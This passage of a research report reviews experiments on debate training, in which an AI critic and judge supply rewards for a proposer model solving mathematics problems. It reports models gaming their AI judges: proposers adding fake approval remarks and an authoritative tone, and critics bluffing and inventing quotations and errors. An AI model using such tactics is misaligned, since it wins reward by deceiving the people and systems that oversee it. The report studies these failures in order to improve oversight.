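Despite the averages, better critiques did help on five of ten programming problems, because they contained a worked counterexample. One problem asks how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network with *N* arms of length *M*. The proposed program uses the formula *N* × *M* × (*N* × *M* + *N* − 1), which fits the problem's sample but is wrong. Two critiques worked through the case of two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6. The weaker critique also calculated the answer as 6 and described the match as accidental, and the judge still thought the program 59% likely to be correct. The stronger critique calculated 4, and the judge's probability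 dropped to zero.

Arcadia Alignment counts this as a successful counterexample, but the right number is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other. The critique's conclusion that the formula is wrong was correct, but its calculation was faulty, and the judge gave it the full reward. In training, that reward would reinforce the faulty calculation along with the correct conclusion.

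The finding that the critic needs no optimising is tentative, because the researchers could not have detected a small benefit and their questions may have been too easy for a stronger critic to matter. Best-of-N also treats every question separately, so unlike training, it can't find a trick that works on all of them. Kenton and colleagues found signs that this difference matters. When they trained on only a fifth of their problems, the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than the ability to solve problems did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific.

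Their preliminary training runs with a fixed critic also did no better than training with no critic, and sometimes did worse. They conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. This contradicts what the best-of-N results suggested. Training applies far more optimization pressure than best-of-N, so these runs are probably the better guide to training, though the team gives few details about them.

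### What happens without a critic

A lone judge is easy to exploit. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics while suppressing their written reasoning, so that they got most problems wrong. The judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, but only 20% were correct, the same as before. This 74-point gap was close to the maximum of 80 points possible at 20% accuracy.

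Using better judges or more judges did not solve the problem. The wrong answers also fooled judges from other model families, and a strict panel from three families still accepted 55% of them. According to Zhou, a judge shown a finished answer rates how plausible it is, and plausible wrong answers are easy to find.

Kenton and colleagues saw the same thing with stronger models and harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. When the judge assessed solutions without a critic, accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the reward kept growing. The proposer had learned to write in an authoritative tone and to add remarks that read as if someone had already approved the solution. These remarks appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training,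 and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The team tried two simpler remedies. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions sped up the hacking. Making the proposer write in short numbered steps, so the judge could check each one, lowered peak accuracy and led to a steeper decline.

### Training with a critic

Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts correlated with the truth for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. The table shows peak accuracy on problems held out of training.

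| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic (RLAIF) | 72.6 |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7 |
| Answer key (RLVR) | 77.3 |

Debate scored 74.7, which is 2.1 points above RLAIF's 72.6. RLVR, which uses the answer key, scored 77.3, or 4.7 points above RLAIF. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the points lost by using the weaker judge instead of the answer key. That percentage is uncertain because it is a ratio of two small differences and the RLVR figure comes from a single run. If the true RLVR peak were one point higher, the share would be 37%, and if it were one point lower, 57%.

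The team estimates a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The peak also makes RLAIF look better than it would in practice, because a developer without an answer key would probably train past it. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider stability more important than the extra two points.

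The judge solved 66.7% of the problems by itself. All three methods raised the model's accuracy on the same problems from slightly below that level to well above it. A weak supervisor can thus train a stronger model to some extent even without debate, and debate mostly adds protection against training for too long.

Irving and his co-authors had feared in 2018 that training might cycle between honesty and lying. To check for this, the team matched proposers from one stage of training against critics from slightly earlier and later stages. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the proposer for the first 40%, and after that neither changed much. The team found no clear sign of cycling.

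### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

To test a wider gap in ability between the proposer and the judge, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem by itself. With this judge, training without a critic failed quickly. A critique helped, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer helped more, raising accuracy to nearly what the normal judge had achieved with a critique alone. A rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge.

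This is some of the best evidence so far that extra turns can help when the judge sees all the material. Earlier tests with finished models, including the one by Elasky's team, found that rebuttals hardly changed the verdict. Perhaps those judges could check enough themselves, or perhaps rebuttals matter only once training has produced critics that make false accusations.

When arguing before the weakened judge, the critic relied on bluffs and sometimes made up quotations from the solution, while the proposer's rebuttals became more strident and accusing. Still, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read. The team calls this tentative evidence for longer debates, but says it had hoped both sides would behave better.

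In another test, the proposer was instructed to give a wrong final answer. Accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the usual peak, because solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win than defending a deliberate mistake. The proposer also learned to ignore the instruction when trained without a critic, so this behavior came more from the reward than from the debate. Debate's advantage was again that accuracy stayed high afterwards.

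With the weakened judge, the team also told the critic to mislead. Training did not stop the critic from inventing errors or the judge from believing them, though the proposer still reached about the same accuracy. An instruction is easy to override, and the researchers call this a mild test. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be much harder to correct.

### Keeping the critic in check

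All these results depend on a limit on the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer replies, and the judge, which was biased towards long arguments, sided with it on almost every problem. The team reports that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, although critics with 150 words became more aggressive and could sometimes dominate. Kenton and colleagues think players trained through debate will probably learn to hack the judge by default unless the rules restrict them.

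The critic has an advantage in this game because it reads the solution before choosing its attack, while the proposer must write one that survives any attack. Up to a point this is useful, since it forces the proposer to be careful. The team compares the critic to a lawyer who has to argue a case whatever the facts are. They accept that the critic may lie, because nobody will use its critiques after training.

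Telling the critic to be honest had little effect. In most runs it was told to confirm correct solutions and to criticise only errors that changed the answer. Early in training it often conceded, but conceding lowered its reward, and by late in training it rarely did so and behaved just like a critic told to attack. Some of its objections correctly identified steps that the proposer had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, which won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

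A word limit is a crude fix, because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. A critic that can't explain it within the limit will lose to a wrong solution, and training will then reward the error.

A further experiment suggests that the judge is also part of the problem. The researchers trained critics with the correct answers while keeping the proposer fixed. A critic that only had to say whether a solution was correct learned to do so reasonably well, but one that had to persuade the judge to reach the correct verdict improved slowly. The model could therefore recognise many errors that it could not get the judge to accept, either because the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or because the judge tended not to change its verdict.

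### Why the two mathematics experiments differ

The Qwen experiment reported judge hacking that got worse with training, while Kenton and colleagues reported that debate reduces it. The results differ partly because different players did the hacking. Kenton's team mainly compared debate with a setup in which a proposer fools a lone judge into accepting wrong solutions. In the Qwen experiment, the critic fooled the judge into rejecting correct ones. A critic can prevent wrong acceptances while causing wrong rejections. Wrong rejections do less harm in training, which would explain why Qwen's accuracy kept rising despite the hacking.

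The set-ups also differed in ways that favour a dishonest critic in one and restrain it in the other:

| | Qwen experiment | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Mostly within the proposer's ability from the start | Slightly under two thirds solved at the start |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Length of a critique | Up to 768 tokens (several hundred words) | 50 to 150 words |
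| Private reasoning | Also up to 768 tokens | No word limit |
| Last speaker | Critic | Critic, or proposer if there is a rebuttal |

Kenton's team stresses the difficulty of the problems. If nine solutions in ten are correct, an honest critic should lose nine debates in ten, and it can win more only by attacking correct solutions. The team thinks Qwen's private reasoning was restricted to make the problems hard enough, but the restriction also left the critic little room to look for real errors.

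The length of critiques may matter at least as much. Without a word limit, the Gemini critic also came to dominate the game, so neither experiment shows a critic that stays honest when its critiques are unrestricted. The judge's strength probably contributed too, since bluffs easily swayed the weakened Gemini judge. Finding out which difference matters most would require runs that change only one at a time. In an October 2026 review of these results, Carro and colleagues call debate training promising but describe the exploitation of judges as an open problem.

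### From mathematics to released models

No developer appears to have said publicly that it trained a released model by debate. Kenton and colleagues present their runs as research and name no product that uses the method. They expect developers to rely more on AI judges, with current models supplying the rewards for the next generation, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, too many for a person to rate quickly enough. People would design the debate rules and audit the results instead of rating answers.

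Debate training takes more compute than RLAIF. In Kenton's runs, only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions, and the team had to cut the size of each update to a quarter to keep training stable, so accuracy took longer to peak. The two roles may also interfere with each other when they share one model, but using two models would double the memory needed.

Mathematics is also an unusual test, because every problem has one right answer. The judge only had to decide whether the final answer was correct, which can make its work harder than debate's designers intended. If the critic exposes a faulty step, the answer may still be right, and the judge then has to solve the problem itself to find out. On open-ended work, such as research or well-written code, a plausible argument may be harder to tell from a sound one, and there is no answer key to show when the judge has started to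 fail. The team suggests training small models on such tasks and measuring the results with a more powerful judge that takes no part in the training. The stronger judge could catch some of the training judge's errors, but not the ones they share.
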